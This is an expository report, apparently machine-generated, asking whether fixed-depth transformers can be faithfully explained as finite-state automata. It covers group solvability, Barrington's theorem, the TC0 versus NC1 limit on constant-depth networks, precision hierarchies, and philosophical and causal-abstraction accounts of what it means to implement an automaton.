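# Can a fixed-depth network be given a faithful finite-state automaton explanation?

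## Automata, fixed-depth networks and the question

A finite-state automaton is a simple mathematical machine that reads a string of symbols one at a time and carries forward only its current state, which is one of a finite number. A turnstile is an example, with locked and unlocked as its states and coins and pushes as its symbols. Neural networks that process sequences are much harder to describe, because they carry forward a long list of real numbers that nobody chose by hand. For more than thirty years, researchers have tried to explain trained networks by finding automata that match them.

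Automaton explanations are practical because anyone can draw a small automaton, go through its states and check whether it can ever reach a bad one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, mention credit scoring and medical diagnosis, where people have to validate a model before they use it. Early work on these explanations dealt with recurrent networks, which contain a loop much like an automaton's. Today's language models are mostly transformers, which have a fixed number of layers and no loop inside a single pass over the input. It is much less obvious that an automaton can describe how a transformer works, even if it predicts the outputs perfectly.

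### States, symbols and maps

An automaton has a finite set of states Q, a finite alphabet Σ of input symbols, and a transition function δ that gives the next state from the current state and the next symbol:

q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t)

Here σ_t is the t-th symbol, q_t is the state after reading it, and q_0 is the starting state. A machine with no outputs is strictly a semiautomaton, but this report uses "automaton" for both. The notation comes from *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022), and much of the later work adopts that paper's framework.

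The smallest useful example is parity. There are two states, 0 and 1, and two symbols, also 0 and 1. Reading a 0 leaves the state alone and reading a 1 changes it, so the state records whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, picture a world that contains a single light switch. On the string 10110 the run goes like this:

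| Step | start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | – | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| State | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

There are three 1s, an odd number, and the final state is 1.

For a fixed symbol, δ is a function from states to states, so each symbol defines a map. With two states, only four such maps exist: keep, flip, set to 0 and set to 1. In the parity automaton, the symbol 0 is "keep" and the symbol 1 is "flip". A string of symbols also defines a map, which applies the symbols' maps in order. Flip followed by flip is keep, flip followed by keep is flip, and a parity string of any length gives one of those two maps.

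An automaton's transition monoid is the set of all state-to-state maps that strings can produce, with composition as the operation. A monoid is a set with an associative operation and an identity element, here the map that changes nothing. If every map in the set also has an inverse in the set, the monoid is a group. Parity's transition monoid is the group with two elements. A one-bit memory cell with the symbols "keep", "set to 0" and "set to 1" has a transition monoid that is not a group, because the two "set" maps erase the previous bit and so have no inverse.

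Associativity means that the brackets can go anywhere without changing the result. The earlier string 10110 is flip, keep, flip, flip, keep. The first pair composes to flip, the second pair composes to keep, and the leftover symbol is keep. Together they compose to flip, which sends the starting state 0 to 1, as in the table. This calculation doesn't use the state after the second or third symbol. If the state is written as a column with a single 1 and each symbol as a square matrix of zeros and ones, running the automaton is matrix multiplication, which can also be grouped in any way. Computing the product of a sequence of monoid elements, which algebraists call the word problem, is state tracking in algebraic form.

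Parity is unusually easy because the order of the symbols doesn't matter. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) identifies S3, the group of the six permutations of three objects, as the smallest symmetric group in which order does matter. For example, swapping the first two places of ABC and then the last two gives BCA, but making the same swaps in the opposite order gives CAB.

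There are 120 permutations of five objects, which together form the group S5. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) gives an example of combining two of them. The permutation 42315 swaps the objects in first and fourth place, so ABCDE becomes DBCAE. Then 12534 moves the object in third place to fifth, the fourth to third and the fifth to fourth, which gives DBAEC. The single permutation 32514 turns ABCDE directly into DBAEC.

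An automaton can have fewer states than its transition monoid has maps, and the two numbers are easy to confuse. An automaton that follows one ball among five cups, with swaps of cups as its symbols, has only five states, but its transition monoid is all of S5. An automaton that follows all the balls at once has 120 states and the same monoid. Liu and colleagues are counting group elements when they put the smallest automaton of the hard kind at 60 states, and five states are enough for an automaton of that kind.

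### What makes a group solvable

The permutations of three objects form a solvable group, but the permutations of five do not. A finite group is solvable if one can build it from modular counters, which are machines that add and wrap round at some number, as a clock does at twelve. Parity is a counter that wraps round at two.

S3 can be decomposed into two counters. Liu and colleagues describe an automaton whose state is a pair (s, b), where s is a place on a ring and b is a direction, +1 or −1. The symbol "advance" moves s one place in direction b, and "reverse" changes the sign of b. With a ring of three places, there are six states, and the state changes produced by sequences of symbols form a group with the same structure as S3. The direction b is a mod-2 counter that updates independently of s, and the place s is a mod-3 counter that counts in direction b. The order of the symbols therefore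 matters in the combined machine, although it doesn't matter in either counter alone.

Merrill and colleagues formally define a solvable group G as one with a chain of subgroups 1 = G_0 < G_1 < … < G_k = G, where each G_{i−1} is normal in G_i and each quotient G_i/G_{i−1} is abelian. A group is abelian if the order in which its elements are combined makes no difference. A subgroup is normal if counting all its elements as "no change" still leaves a group, which is called the quotient. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) illustrates this with the integers, where counting all even numbers as no change leaves the two-element group of even and odd. In S3, counting the three rotations as no change also leaves parity as the quotient.

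S5 starts the same way. Every permutation is a product of either an even or an odd number of swaps, and that parity can be factored out as a mod-2 counter. This leaves A5, the group of the 60 even permutations. A5 is not abelian, and its only normal subgroups are the trivial one and A5 itself, so the procedure cannot reduce it further. A5 is the smallest non-solvable group, while the group of permutations of four objects is still solvable.

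Most automata have some symbols that overwrite, so their transition monoids are not groups. Krohn and Rhodes proved in 1965 that every finite automaton, including these, breaks down into groups and memory cells, wired so that each component reads only the input and the components before it. An automaton is solvable if the groups in its transition monoid are all solvable. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) describes these components in programming terms. Assigning a new value to a variable acts as a memory cell, and adding a constant to a variable, with wrap-around, acts as a modular counter. A program that does only those things gives a solvable automaton, but one that can swap the contents of five variables at will does not.

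### A transformer's forward pass

A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output. A transformer first turns each of the T input symbols into a vector, a list of perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, which also contains information about the symbol's position. It then passes these T vectors through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and a per-position part.

Attention moves information between positions. Position i computes a score for every position j up to and including itself by taking the dot product of a "query" vector from i and a "key" vector from j. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and position i receives the weighted average of "value" vectors from those positions. The weights can spread evenly, which gives an average over everything so far, or concentrate on one position, which amounts to looking up a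 single earlier item. A small feedforward network then processes each position separately, using the same parameters at every position. Attention and the feedforward network each add their output to the position's existing vector, so later layers can still use what earlier layers computed.

A transformer's depth, L, is its number of layers. Its designers choose L before training, and each layer has its own weights. A longer input adds positions but not layers, so a 16-layer transformer processes a string in 16 rounds whether the string has ten symbols or ten thousand. Liu and colleagues note that a transformer with as few as six layers may have a context of thousands of tokens (the units of text a model reads).

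### The recurrent network's loop

A recurrent network works through its input in order and updates a hidden vector h at each step:

h_t = g(h_{t−1}, u_t)

where u_t is the vector for the t-th symbol and g is the same learned function every time. This has exactly the form of q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t), with real-valued vectors in place of a finite set of states. A recurrent network can therefore run any automaton at any length, provided that g can represent δ. The price is T steps that have to happen one after another, where the transformer needs only L.

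A transformer can't copy this loop directly. At any layer, position t can read only what the layer below computed, so if the state at t depends on the state at t−1, it must be computed at least one layer higher. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) describes the state as moving up through the layers with every input until there are none left. At one update per layer, a 16-layer transformer can make 16 updates.

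Automaton extraction began with recurrent networks. Watrous and Kuhn (1991), in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, trained networks on strings of 0s and 1s and showed how to extract an automaton from them. Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked on networks that learn a grammar from example strings. The usual method was to divide the space of hidden vectors into cells, treat each cell as a state, and record which cell leads to which on each symbol.

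Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, identify a weakness in how an early method divided up a network's hidden states. It split every hidden dimension into equal intervals, which was feasible for a network with 8 hidden values but not for one with hundreds. They started instead with a single cell covering all hidden states and split it only when a concrete input showed that it was too coarse. A classical learning algorithm, L*, proposed automata, and they used the network itself to settle any disagreement. Some of their networks had reached 100% accuracy on training and test data, yet the method still found strings that those networks misclassified. Weiss and colleagues explicitly acknowledge that the method does not prove that the final automaton and the network agree on every string.

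All of these methods rely on the fact that in a recurrent network, h_t and the next symbol together determine h_{t+1}, so h_t is an obvious place to look for a state. A transformer has no such vector, because it computes one vector per layer at each position, and the next position may draw on all the earlier positions again.

### The question

Transformers can still learn to predict an automaton's states accurately on strings much longer than they are deep. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers to track 19 different automata, including permutations of five objects, over strings of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs got more than 99% of the states right on fresh strings from the same distribution. Sixteen layers can't perform a hundred updates in a row, so these networks must have been doing something other than stepping through the states.

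Liu and colleagues call a way of computing an automaton's states a shortcut if the depth it needs grows more slowly than the length of the input. The bracketing trick from the parity example, known as an associative scan, is a shortcut that works for every automaton. One layer composes the maps of neighbouring symbols, the next composes the maps of neighbouring pairs, and so on, which covers 100 symbols in seven rounds. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) raises two possibilities for transformers that learn to drop their written-out intermediate steps. Such a network could end up with the steps stacked over about T layers, or with a shallower parallel computation that looks nothing like them.

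In a scan, the top layer may well hold the correct state q_t at every position, even though the network computed none of those states from the one before it. The layers in between mostly hold transition maps for stretches of the string. An automaton drawn from the network's outputs would get every answer right, but its transitions would not correspond to any step the network takes. Whether it explains the network depends partly on what counts as implementing an automaton and partly on a limit from complexity theory. Under a standard conjecture, constant-depth networks cannot track non-solvable automata at all lengths. An explanation needs a function, called a state map, that specifies which activations stand for which states, and it must also specify how far the correspondence goes.

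Given that limit, three kinds of account remain on offer for an automaton such as five-object permutations:

- A length-bounded account claims the automaton only for inputs up to a stated length.
- A shortcut account gives the parallel computation by which the network reaches the automaton's state.
- An approximate account claims that the automaton holds up to a measured error on a stated distribution of inputs, as when Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, estimates the transition probabilities of a four-state random process from a small transformer's activations and measures how far they are from the true ones.

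An account can be of more than one kind. For example, an associative scan in a seven-layer network is a shortcut, and if each layer doubles the number of symbols covered, it also stops working after 128 symbols.

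## Why constant depth cannot track every automaton

A seven-layer scan stops working after 128 symbols, but a scan is only one way to use seven layers. Proving that no network with a fixed number of layers works at every length requires an argument that covers all such networks. Complexity theorists worked out most of that argument in the 1980s for circuits made of simple logic gates. The argument carries over to transformers because fairly weak circuits can compute whatever a transformer computes, as long as the transformer's numbers don't have too many bits.

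### From transformers to circuits

A Boolean circuit takes n input bits and feeds them through gates, each of which outputs a single bit. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem for inputs of every length takes a family of circuits, one for each n. The important properties of a family are how quickly its size and depth grow with n.

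TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with majority gates. A majority gate takes any number of inputs and outputs 1 if at least half of them are 1. Adding constant 0s or 1s to the inputs makes the gate test whether at least k of the original inputs are 1. Five of these gates, with k = 1 to 5, can count the 1s in 10110. The first three output 1 and the other two output 0, so the string contains exactly three 1s, and a few more levels of gates turn this into the parity, "odd". A string of n bits needs n tests, but they run in parallel, so the depth stays the same.

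Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that log-precision transformers compute only functions in TC0, and *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* takes its upper bound for transformers from them. Log precision means that, on an input of length n, each number in the network has at most c log₂ n bits for some constant c. Each number therefore has at most n^c possible values, so a table with n^c entries can hold the results of any operation on one number, and a table with n^(2c) entries can hold the results of any operation on two. Both tables have polynomial size, and a constant-depth circuit can look up their entries to compute the products, quotients and exponentials in softmax.

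The remaining operation is adding up long lists of numbers, which attention does whenever it averages over all the earlier positions. Majority gates can add n numbers at constant depth by an extension of the counting trick. Each transformer layer therefore becomes a block of gates whose depth doesn't depend on n, and L layers become a stack of L blocks.

### Turning a formula into permutations

The other half of the argument is about a larger class, NC1, which contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve in logarithmic depth. Rossman and Srinivasan (2019) define this class as the languages that polynomial-size Boolean formulas can decide. A formula is an expression such as (x₁ AND x₂) OR (NOT x₃).

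NC1 contains all of TC0, because two-input gates can compute a majority in logarithmic depth. NC1 also contains state tracking for every finite automaton. The bracketing used on the parity string is a tree of logarithmic depth, and each node composes two maps drawn from a finite set, which takes a fixed number of gates.

Barrington proved in 1986 that composing permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1. His construction turns a formula into a list of instructions, each of which reads one input bit and applies a permutation that depends on it. The product of these permutations gives the formula's value. Anything that can track five objects through a long series of permutations can therefore evaluate every formula in the class. A problem in NC1 that is as hard as any other in the class is called NC1-complete.

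The construction is easiest to follow in cycle notation, which differs from the notation used earlier for permutations. The cycle (12345) moves the object in place 1 to place 2, the object in place 2 to place 3, and so on, and the object in place 5 back to place 1. A program represents a formula by a five-cycle c if the product of the program's instructions is c when the formula is true and the identity when it is false. A single variable x₁ needs only one instruction, "apply c if x₁ is 1".

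An AND takes four instructions. Let a = (12345) and b = (13542), whose inverses are (54321) and (24531). The program for x₁ AND x₂ is:

1. Apply a if x₁ is 1.
2. Apply b if x₂ is 1.
3. Apply the inverse of a if x₁ is 1.
4. Apply the inverse of b if x₂ is 1.

If x₁ is 0, only b and its inverse are left, and they cancel. If x₂ is 0, a and its inverse cancel. If both are 1, all four permutations apply, and composing them from left to right gives

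(12345)(13542)(54321)(24531) = (13254)

One can check this by following each object through the four steps:

| Starting place | after a | after b | after inverse of a | after inverse of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

So 1 goes to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 4 and 4 back to 1. The product is a five-cycle exactly when both variables are 1, so the four instructions act as an AND gate.

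Algebraists call a product of this form, a then b then the two inverses, a commutator. It is the identity whenever the order of a and b doesn't matter, because each then cancels with its inverse. The trick therefore fails for a modular counter, where additions can be done in any order.

We can build a program for a larger formula by replacing each instruction with a program for a subformula. The program above ends in the cycle (13254), but the next gate up may need a different five-cycle, such as the cycle a or its inverse. All five-cycles have the same shape, so renumbering the five places can turn any one into any other. Applying the same renumbering to every instruction gives a program of the same length that ends in the required cycle.

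NOT also adds no instructions. If a program represents the formula by the inverse of c, composing its last instruction with c makes the product c when the formula is false and the identity when it is true. OR can be built from AND and NOT, because x OR y is the same as NOT (NOT x AND NOT y).

Only AND and OR gates make the program longer. Each uses both of its subprograms twice, so the result is at most four times as long as the longer subprogram. A formula of depth d therefore becomes a program of at most 4^d instructions. If d = c log₂ n for a constant c, this bound is n^(2c), which is polynomial in n.

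Every permutation in these programs is even, so the construction works inside A5, but it fails inside any solvable group. In S3, for example, the commutator of two permutations is always a rotation or the identity, and rotations commute with each other, so a second level of AND gates would always produce the identity. Larger solvable groups allow a few more levels, but each has a fixed maximum. In A5, commutators generate all of A5, so the nesting can continue to any depth.

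### The limit on transformers

If transformers of some fixed depth, with log precision and polynomial width, could track five-object permutations at every length, then TC0 circuits could too. One more level of gates in front of such a circuit could convert a formula's input bits into the permutations in the formula's program. The combined circuit would evaluate the formula and still have constant depth and polynomial size. Every problem in NC1 would then be in TC0, and the two classes would be equal.

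Liu and colleagues prove this for all non-solvable automata in their Theorem 4. For sufficiently large T, no transformer with O(log T) precision, depth independent of T and width polynomial in T can simulate a non-solvable automaton at length T, unless TC0 = NC1. Their definitions allow a different network for each length, so the theorem rules out both a single trained network that generalises to all lengths and a series of fixed-depth networks with new weights and a larger width for every T.

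By contrast, Liu and colleagues show in their Theorem 2 that a transformer can simulate any solvable automaton at a depth that depends on the number of states but not on T. They break the automaton into modular counters and memory cells, as Krohn and Rhodes did, and simulate each component with one layer. The bound on the width includes a term that grows doubly exponentially in the number of states, so the theorem mainly proves that such networks exist. If the conjecture holds, the two theorems together put the boundary for constant depth exactly at solvability.

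Liu and colleagues give 60 states for the smallest non-solvable automaton, one for each arrangement of five objects that even permutations can produce. An automaton that follows only one marked object under the same permutations needs just five states. Barrington's construction confirms that this smaller automaton is no easier to track. A five-cycle moves every object, so the position of any one object reveals the answer. In the AND program, the object that starts in place 1 ends in place 3 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and otherwise ends where it began. Four states are too few, because every group in the transition monoid of a four-state automaton consists of permutations of at most four things, and all such groups are solvable.

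If TC0 and NC1 differ, there is a five-state automaton that no fixed-depth network within these bounds on width and precision can follow exactly on strings of every length. However well the automaton fits such a network in tests, the two disagree on some strings.

### What the limit leaves open

The theorem rules out tracking that is exact, at unbounded length, with fixed depth. Dropping any one of these conditions changes the situation.

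The theorem does not rule out constant-depth networks for strings of bounded length. It gives no figure for how large T has to be, and a wide enough network will work at any particular T. Liu and colleagues point out that a constant-depth network could memorise the answer for every string, although with two symbols and T = 100 it would have to store about 10^30 answers. They also describe a compromise in which √T layers each carry out √T transitions, at a width that grows like the number of symbols to the power √T. With two symbols and T = 100, this means ten layers that each distinguish 1,024 chunks of ten symbols, which a real network could easily do. At T = 10,000 it means 100 layers and 10^30 chunks. The theorem is about this kind of growth, and experiments on strings of 100 symbols are far too short for it to matter.

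The limit also disappears if the depth can grow with the input length. Logarithmic depth is enough for every automaton, using the scan. Liu and colleagues describe that depth as optimal unless the classes are equal, but the conjecture that they differ excludes only constant depth. A layer could compose blocks of about log T maps by looking up the result in a table of polynomial size, which would reduce the depth to roughly log T / log log T.

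The theorem concerns networks that are right on every string, so it doesn't directly rule out one that is right on 99% of them. Whether a network can be that accurate at every string length depends on the distribution the strings are drawn from.

The automaton that follows one ball among five cups is still non-solvable if we add a symbol that puts the ball in cup 1 wherever it was before. But if that symbol makes up a tenth of a random string, it occurs among the last 44 symbols more than 99% of the time, and the symbols before it don't affect where the ball ends up. Six layers of a scan cover 64 symbols, so a fixed-depth network can be more than 99% accurate on these strings at any length.

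Without the extra symbol, the opposite is true. Let the symbols be permutations drawn uniformly at random from A5, and suppose that a fixed-depth network computes their product correctly on 60% of random strings at every length. Any particular string g₁, …, g_T can then be disguised as a random one. Choose random permutations r₁, …, r_T, let r₀ be the identity, and replace each g_i with

r_{i−1}⁻¹ g_i r_i

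The new symbols are uniformly random and independent. In their product, each r except the last cancels with the inverse next to it, which leaves g₁…g_T r_T, and composing with the inverse of r_T recovers the original answer. A majority vote over many disguises of the same string will be right almost every time. Both the disguising and the voting take constant depth, and for each length some fixed list of disguises works for every string. The network's 60% accuracy would thus give an exact method in TC0, and TC0 would equal NC1.

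An approximate automaton explanation of a fixed-depth network can therefore hold at every input length if the automaton keeps being reset. If the automaton tracks random permutations of five objects, even an approximate explanation must be limited to inputs up to some maximum length, as an exact one must.

### Four levels, and the effect of precision

Solvability is the last of several boundaries between classes of automata. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (November 2026) sorts automata into four nested levels by their transition monoid.

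| Level | Condition on M | Components | Example in a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| r-trivial | xM = yM only if x = y | write-once cells | setting a constant |
| aperiodic | for every x, some n with xⁿ = xⁿ⁺¹ | memory cells | overwriting a variable with a new value |
| soluble | every group in M is solvable | memory cells and modular counters | adding 5 to a variable, with wrap-around |
| general finite | none | also groups such as A5 | swapping variables |

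In the first condition, xM is the set of maps reachable from x by reading further symbols. If two different maps can each lead to the other, the monoid isn't r-trivial, so automata at this level never return to an earlier state after leaving it. A gate that opens at the first coin and stays open is r-trivial, but the turnstile isn't, because a push locks it again.

The turnstile is aperiodic, meaning that after enough repetitions of any input string, repeating it again has no effect. For example, a second coin does nothing to an unlocked turnstile. Parity is not aperiodic, because another flip always changes the state, but it is a modular counter and so belongs to the soluble level. Swaps belong to the general level only when there are at least five variables.

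These levels match classes of circuits. The aperiodic automata are the ones in AC0, the class of constant-depth circuits with AND and OR gates but no majority gates. If TC0 and NC1 differ, the soluble automata are the ones in TC0. NC1 contains all finite automata.

Which level a transformer reaches depends on how many bits its numbers have. For transformers with ordinary softmax attention, the known results are:

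| Precision | Automata that the transformer can track at all lengths |
|---|---|
| Fixed: a constant number of bits | r-trivial ones only |
| Mixed: constant, except inside attention's sums | some aperiodic ones, but not all |
| Log: bits grow as log n | soluble ones at most, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |

An example with averaging shows why precision matters so much. Suppose a network counts the 1s in a string by attending evenly to all n positions. The average is k/n if the string has k 1s and (k+1)/n if it has one more. Telling these apart takes about log₂ n bits, which is about 10 for a string of a thousand symbols and 20 for a million. With any constant number of bits, rounding erases the difference once the string is long enough.

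The fixed-precision result depends on how the network rounds numbers. If it adds floating-point numbers from left to right in the standard way, it can also recognise some aperiodic languages. In every model of arithmetic the paper compares, fixed-precision softmax transformers stay between the first and second levels. It is still unknown whether log-precision softmax transformers can track every soluble automaton.

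The paper does settle this for an idealised form of attention, in which each position attends equally to the highest-scoring positions and ignores the rest. With log precision, such a transformer can track every soluble automaton and, if TC0 ≠ NC1, no others. The proof uses one layer for a memory cell and eight for a counter modulo a prime, and stacks these blocks in the order of the Krohn–Rhodes decomposition. Unlike Theorem 2 of Liu and colleagues, this result gives a single network that works at every length.

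The limits for fixed and mixed precision don't depend on any conjecture. They also apply more directly to real networks, which store numbers in a constant number of bits. Read strictly, they mean that no real softmax transformer can track parity at all lengths, although the parity automaton has only two states and is solvable. An automaton account of such a network therefore needs a length bound for almost any automaton that does more than move forward through its states and stop. TC0 and NC1 become relevant when precision grows with the input. There they separate automata that need a length bound only because of rounding from those that more bits would not help.

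A network with a loop doesn't need more bits. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent architecture that updates a matrix with every symbol, can track every finite automaton at fixed precision if its update matrices are allowed to have negative eigenvalues.

### Is the conjecture still open?

As of early December 2026, whether TC0 equals NC1 appears to be an open question. This is less obvious than it would have been a year earlier, because AI systems settled many problems in complexity theory that autumn, and some of the answers went against expert opinion. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve. In response, he had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%. The belief that TC0 and NC1 differ is the same kind of expert judgement,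 so the condition "unless TC0 = NC1" is a real caveat.

VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and OpenAI each proved on 23 November, is the new result that sounds most relevant, but it doesn't separate TC0 from NC1. Those classes are defined by Boolean circuits, which operate on bits, while VP ≠ VNP concerns algebraic circuits, which add and multiply numbers. It shows that no algebraic circuit of polynomial size computes the permanent of a matrix, which has the same formula as the determinant but with all the signs positive. Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on his blog Computational Complexity, that the result doesn't imply the analogous separation for Boolean circuits or provide a technique for separating the traditional classes.

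OpenAI's large release of proofs in October doesn't seem to include an answer either. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of that release, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, and none of the titles is about TC0 and NC1. One group concerns depth-three circuits. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) extends that work, but for AC0, which has no majority gates. The StateBench paper, dated 3 November, still lists TC0 ≠ NC1 as an assumption.

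Direct progress on TC0 has been slow. Chen, Tal and Wang (2026), in *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits*, call it the frontier class for proving what circuits can't compute, and note that it captures what constant-depth neural networks can compute. Their theorem, from March, covers only circuits with two levels of threshold gates, which compare a weighted sum of their inputs with a cut-off. They show that such circuits need nearly n^2.5 gates to compute some function from a class of problems far harder than anything in NC1. In August, Nag (2026), in *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM◦THR and THR◦THR*, proved a nearly cubic lower bound on the number of wires, again for two levels.

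Separating TC0 from NC1 would require proving that a problem as easy as composing permutations needs threshold circuits of more than polynomial size at every constant depth. Current results are far from this. According to the entry *Extend the nontrivial-SAT frontier past ACC0∘THR* in an online list of open problems, as of August 2026 nobody had an algorithm for analysing three-level circuits that was noticeably faster than brute force. Even such an algorithm would show only that TC0 doesn't contain NQP, a class that includes all of NP and is much larger than NC1.

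Fortnow describes the general difficulty in a post about P versus NP, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026). A proof that P ≠ NP would have to show, among other things, that there is a hard problem that a neural network cannot solve with any set of weights. The task for TC0 has the same form but is narrower, because the networks have constant depth.

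Known lower bounds may still be close to what is needed to separate TC0 from NC1. Researchers have known since the 1990s that threshold circuits of depth d need at least about n^(1+c^−d) wires to compute parity, with c around 2.41. This is only slightly more than one wire per input bit. Chen and Tell proved in 2019 that a bound of the same form would separate TC0 from NC1 if it held for every c greater than 1 and for an NC1-complete problem, such as composing permutations of five objects. The remaining step might therefore be to lower c and extend the bound from parity to a harder problem, but nobody had done this by August 2026.

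If the classes turned out to be equal, every finite automaton would have constant-depth circuits of polynomial size, and Theorem 4 would no longer rule anything out. A fixed-depth transformer might then be able to track permutations of five objects over inputs of any length, given enough precision. It still couldn't do so by stepping through the states, so it would need a kind of shortcut that nobody has yet described.

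## What it takes for a network to implement an automaton

A shortcut and a step-by-step process can give the same answer on every string, so outputs alone don't show whether a network implements an automaton. The evidence has to come from inside the network, through a map from its internal states to the automaton's states. Philosophers of mind argued decades ago that if this map can be chosen freely enough, any object implements any automaton.

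### Putnam's rock

Hilary Putnam gave the best-known version of this argument in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*. He claimed that every ordinary physical system realises every finite automaton. For example, a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 would realise an automaton without inputs that alternates between states A and B. Outside radiation and gravity keep changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Let s₁ be the set of physical states it passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second minute, and so on up to s₇. Putnam maps s₁, s₃, s₅ and s₇ to A, and s₂, s₄ and s₆ to B. Under this mapping the rock goes through ABABABA, as the automaton requires, and the same method works for any other automaton without inputs.

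John Searle similarly argued that the wall behind him implements WordStar, an early word processor. Shagrir, in *computation implementation cognition*, points out that if such claims were true, a human and a rock would have the same functional organisation.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that Putnam's mapping covers only what happened to the rock on one occasion. An automaton's transition function also covers what would have happened otherwise. If the automaton has a transition from C to D, some physical states must correspond to C, and the system must be one that would move from any of them to a state corresponding to D, even if it never enters C in practice. Putnam's construction doesn't guarantee this. A slightly different gust of wind at 12:03 might have sent the rock into a physical state that the mapping doesn't cover.

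Bishop's 2002 rejoinder, *Counterfactuals cannot count*, objects to giving this much weight to transitions that never occur. That dispute is about which systems have minds, whereas people want an explanation of a trained network to predict what the network would do on inputs it hasn't received yet.

Chalmers also found that his requirement is weaker than it looks. Suppose a system keeps a record of every input it has received. Each possible input sequence then puts the system in a different physical state, which we can label with the state the automaton would reach on that sequence. All the transitions hold, including those that never occur, because any further input produces a longer record that already has the correct label. If the system has one more adjustable part to stand for states that no input reaches, it implements every automaton with the same input–output behaviour. For example,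 a device that always outputs 0 and records its inputs also implements a machine that tests whether each input is prime and then outputs 0 whatever the result. Chalmers calls this counterintuitive but accepts it for automata whose states have no internal structure.

A transformer is very close to being such a device. Attention can use the vectors for all earlier positions, so the network still has access to the whole string so far when it processes the next symbol. By this standard, a transformer that gives the right outputs would implement every automaton that gives those outputs, however the transformer computed them.

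Chalmers's solution was the combinatorial state automaton, in which a state is a list of components. Each component corresponds to a separate region of the physical system, and the transitions must hold for every combination of component values. Recording the inputs no longer helps much, because to meet this requirement every component would also have to record all the others. With three components, the records would triple in length at each step and be about 5 × 10^47 times longer after 100 steps.

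The ring-and-direction automaton for S3 is a small example. If we treat its six states as unstructured, it needs only six classes of activation. If a network has separate places for the position s and the direction b, there is much more to check. For example, changing b while leaving s alone should make the network count the other way round the ring from then on.

### Causal abstraction

Interpretability researchers now usually state such requirements in the language of causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others, and an intervention overrides some of those rules, for instance by holding a variable at a fixed value. Both an algorithm and a neural network can be written this way. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define implementation by comparing the two under interventions.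 The basic condition is

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is an intervention on the network and ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm. The function τ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. The condition requires that intervening on the network, running it and translating the result with τ gives the same values as translating the intervention with ω and running the algorithm.

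The running example is a task from animal psychology. Given two pairs of objects, the task is to decide whether both pairs match or both differ. The obvious algorithm has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second does, then compares the two. In a small hand-built network, two units take the first pair, x₁ and x₂, as input. One computes x₁ − x₂ and the other x₂ − x₁, and both replace negative results with zero. The units' values are equal exactly when the pair matches, so τ can compute the first variable by checking whether they are equal.

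Each variable in this example has its own set of neurons, so the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that this property is worth requiring because it shows where in the network each variable is, which exact agreement under interventions does not.

The neurons of a trained network rarely group neatly into an algorithm's variables. According to Geiger and colleagues, earlier work on a network trained for this task found no suitable grouping of its neurons, but rotating the vector space of a hidden layer was enough to reveal the variables. They therefore allow the network to be translated before its variables are grouped. On their definition, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the network. Whether a network implements a given algorithm then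 depends on which translations are acceptable.

A second circuit for the same task illustrates the difficulty. It computes whether the first pair matches, but it gets the final answer directly from all four inputs and never compares the second pair on its own. We can still consistently define a variable for the second pair by combining the first comparison with the final answer. But setting "the first pair matches" to true then requires a strange intervention that fixes one component and rewires another so that it depends only on the second pair. A transformer that skips an automaton's intermediate states can raise the same problem, since a complex enough map may be able to reconstruct them.

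### Maps that do too much

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test rules out almost nothing if the translation is unrestricted. They studied interventions that replace part of a network's activations on one input with the corresponding part from another input. They showed that for any algorithm for a task and any network that solves that task, some translation makes every such swap have the effect the algorithm predicts.

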